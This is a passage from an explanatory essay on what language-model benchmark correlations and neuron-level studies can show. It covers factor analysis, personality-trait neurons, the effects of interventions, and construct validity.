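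To find the number of factors, Zhu compared the *eigenvalues* of the benchmark scores, which show how much of the variation each dimension accounts for, with those of random data. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. The largest was 9.53, or 79% of the total, while random data would seldom give more than 1.79. The second was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce. By this rule there is only one factor, so the economic benchmarks don't form a separate one.

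This single factor partly reflects progress over time, since release date explained about half of its variation. In a three-factor version of the analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and for 59.6% after a correction for release date. With so few models, the confidence interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so its size is uncertain.

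Zhu then predicted each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores, and a three-factor summary explained 80.8%. The improvement was statistically reliable, which seems to contradict the finding of a single factor.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a second dimension can be too weak to stand out from random data and still improve predictions slightly. Three factors improved predictions at least as much on the eight other benchmarks, so the improvement isn't evidence of a special economic ability. With another family of prediction methods, which predicted the economic scores less well overall, the plain average did better than the three factors.

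### Neurons for the Big Five

The *Big Five* are the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. The evidence for them comes largely from correlations between people's answers to questionnaires. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) looked for neurons in language models that respond selectively to each trait.

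People who fill in the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire with 60 statements, 12 for each trait, rate how well each statement describes them. Harada and Hamada instead showed a model one statement at a time and told it to name the trait. The BFI-2 counts both "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be quiet" as statements about extraversion, so a neuron that responds to all 12 extraversion statements detects what they are about rather than whether they describe an extravert.

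For each neuron in Llama-3-8B, their main model, they ranked the statements by the neuron's activity and computed a selectivity score called *average precision*. For each statement about the trait, they calculated what share of the statements from the top of the ranking down to that one were about the trait. The score is the average of these shares. If there are six statements and the two about extraversion rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the score is 0.83. If the two rank fifth and sixth, the shares are 1/5 and 2/6, and the score is 0.27.

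Harada and Hamada kept the top 10% of neurons for each trait and compared the sets. For every pair of traits, the sets overlapped far less than expected for random sets, as measured by the Jaccard index. They take this as a sign that the model represents the traits with largely separate neurons.

### Why the overlap is below chance

The selection rule reduces the overlap between the sets of neurons for different traits whatever the model does, because each statement that ranks high for a neuron leaves fewer high places for statements about other traits. For example, if a questionnaire had one statement for each of five traits and neuron activity were random, each trait's statement would rank first for a fifth of all neurons. Two random sets of that size would share 20% of their members on average, but the sets selected this way would share none, because only one statement can rank first for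 each neuron.

With 12 statements per trait, the competition is weaker but still strong. The table shows how three kinds of neuron would score.

| Statements the neuron ranks highest | Score for extraversion | Score for agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 about extraversion | 1.00 | 0.33 at most |
| All 24 about extraversion or agreeableness, in random order | About 0.56 | About 0.56 |
| No preference | About 0.25 | About 0.25 |

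A neuron that responds perfectly to both traits scores well below one that responds to a single trait. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their procedure searches for neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others, not for neurons that respond to a combination of traits.

To see roughly how large the effect could be, suppose we scored each neuron by the average rank of a trait's statements instead of by average precision. The five averages always add up to the same total, so among neurons with random activity, the scores for any two traits have a correlation of −1/4. The top 10% of neurons for one trait would then share only about 4% of their members with the top 10% for another, instead of the 10% expected if the scores were independent. The exact figure would differ for average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

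Even neurons that carry no information about personality should therefore show overlap well below chance. Shuffling the trait labels among the 60 statements and repeating the selection would give a fairer baseline. The grammar tests described earlier avoid this problem because each test had its own sentences, so a unit could rank at the top for two tests at once.

Some of the traits correlate in people, so that agreeable people, for instance, also tend to be conscientious. The neurons for these two traits overlapped relatively little, while those for extraversion overlapped somewhat more with those for several other traits. Harada and Hamada conclude that correlated scores and shared neurons are different kinds of relatedness. That is right in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because the scores describe how people differ in personality, while the neurons help a model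 sort sentences by topic.

### What changing the neurons did

Harada and Hamada then tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it were about another. They set the neurons for the target trait to very high values and the neurons for the original trait to very low ones. They then checked which trait the model named and which trait was predicted by a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to identify the trait from the model's activity.

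| Output | Neurons they changed | Switches to the target trait, best cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Top 30% in layer 16 | Over 80% |
| Model's answer | Top 30% in the whole model | About 50% |
| Model's answer | Layer 16 only | Almost none |

Changing layer 16 could therefore change the probe's output with little effect on the answer, because the probe isn't part of the model and the answer also depends on attention heads and 16 later layers. A researcher looking only at the probe would have greatly overestimated the influence of these neurons.

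The effects on the answer are also hard to attribute to particular traits. When the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. Harada and Hamada suggest that this happens because the neurons for extraversion overlap more with those for other traits. But extraversion was also the easiest trait to induce, and both results would follow if a badly disrupted model tended to answer "Extraversion". Setting a random 30% of neurons to extreme values would test this, but they don't report doing so.

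Even a perfect intervention of this kind would only change how the model classifies descriptions. A model can recognize that "Tends to be quiet" is about extraversion even if its own writing isn't reserved. Harada and Hamada could read the trait from the model's activity about a fifth of the way through its layers. They note that studies of the personality models express in their own answers find the relevant signals in middle and later layers. Recognizing a trait and expressing it may therefore depend on different units. To find out, one could change the neurons for extraversion while the model writes to a stranger at a party, then have people rate how outgoing the text is.

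### When scores and units disagree

Two scores can correlate across models even if no model uses the same units for both tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of shutdown. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and a single dimension accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Petrova and Burden call it a general alignment factor and suggest that training a model on one behaviour may improve others.

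They also acknowledge that the scores might correlate because developers apply similar training to all these behaviours. A company that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on resistance to manipulation. Each behaviour could then depend on its own neurons, and the scores would still correlate because some companies do more of both kinds of work. In that case, training a model on honesty alone might not make it more resistant to manipulation. General capability may also contribute, since the factor correlated at 0.72 with a capability index in the 19 models that had an index score. Even when two tests require the same operation, a network may have learned it twice, as small networks did with addition.

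Two tests can also depend on the same units without their scores being correlated. Two written exams both require students to see the page, but if all the students see well, eyesight explains none of the differences in their marks. Similarly, two grammar tests could depend on the same neurons for whether the subject is singular or plural. If every model represents this equally well, the models' scores will differ only for other reasons, such as how well they handle long sentences in one test and rare names in the other.

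The factor model shows why. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared part with variance V and a separate part with variance 1. The correlation between the tests is

V / (V + 1)

If models differ a lot in the shared part, so that V is 1, the correlation is 0.5. If they hardly differ and V is 0.05, the correlation is about 0.05. Ablating the shared neurons could ruin both scores in either case, because ablation tests what a particular model needs to get a score. Correlations only show which differences between models affect the score.

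The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that this causal account is too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far tied the models' internal parts mainly to narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben recommends starting from a theory of how abilities relate, for example that models with better working memory should also reason better, and checking whether benchmark scores correlate as the theory predicts.

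Freiesleben adds that if there are causal structures behind the scores, they will produce systematic correlations. But only causes that differ between test-takers do this. By Borsboom's definition, the two exams don't measure eyesight among students who all see well, even though no student could pass without it. So finding the units that a test depends on is not enough to show what the test measures in Borsboom's sense. One would also have to show that models differ in what those units do, and that this difference accounts for their different scores.

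Correlated scores may be enough for someone choosing between models, because they help predict how a model will do on a test nobody has run. A developer who wants to change one behaviour without changing another needs evidence about units or directions inside that model. The same units may not matter in the next model, and companies seldom give outsiders the access needed to look for them.

BBQ would be a good test to study in both ways. The correlations suggest that its accuracy score mostly reflects reasoning. Researchers could find the neurons for reasoning in several open models, ablate them, and compare the drop in BBQ accuracy with the drop from ablating neurons for unrelated tests. BBQ has a separate score for stereotyped answers. If accuracy fell but wrong answers became no more stereotyped, that would be direct evidence that the two scores depend on different things.
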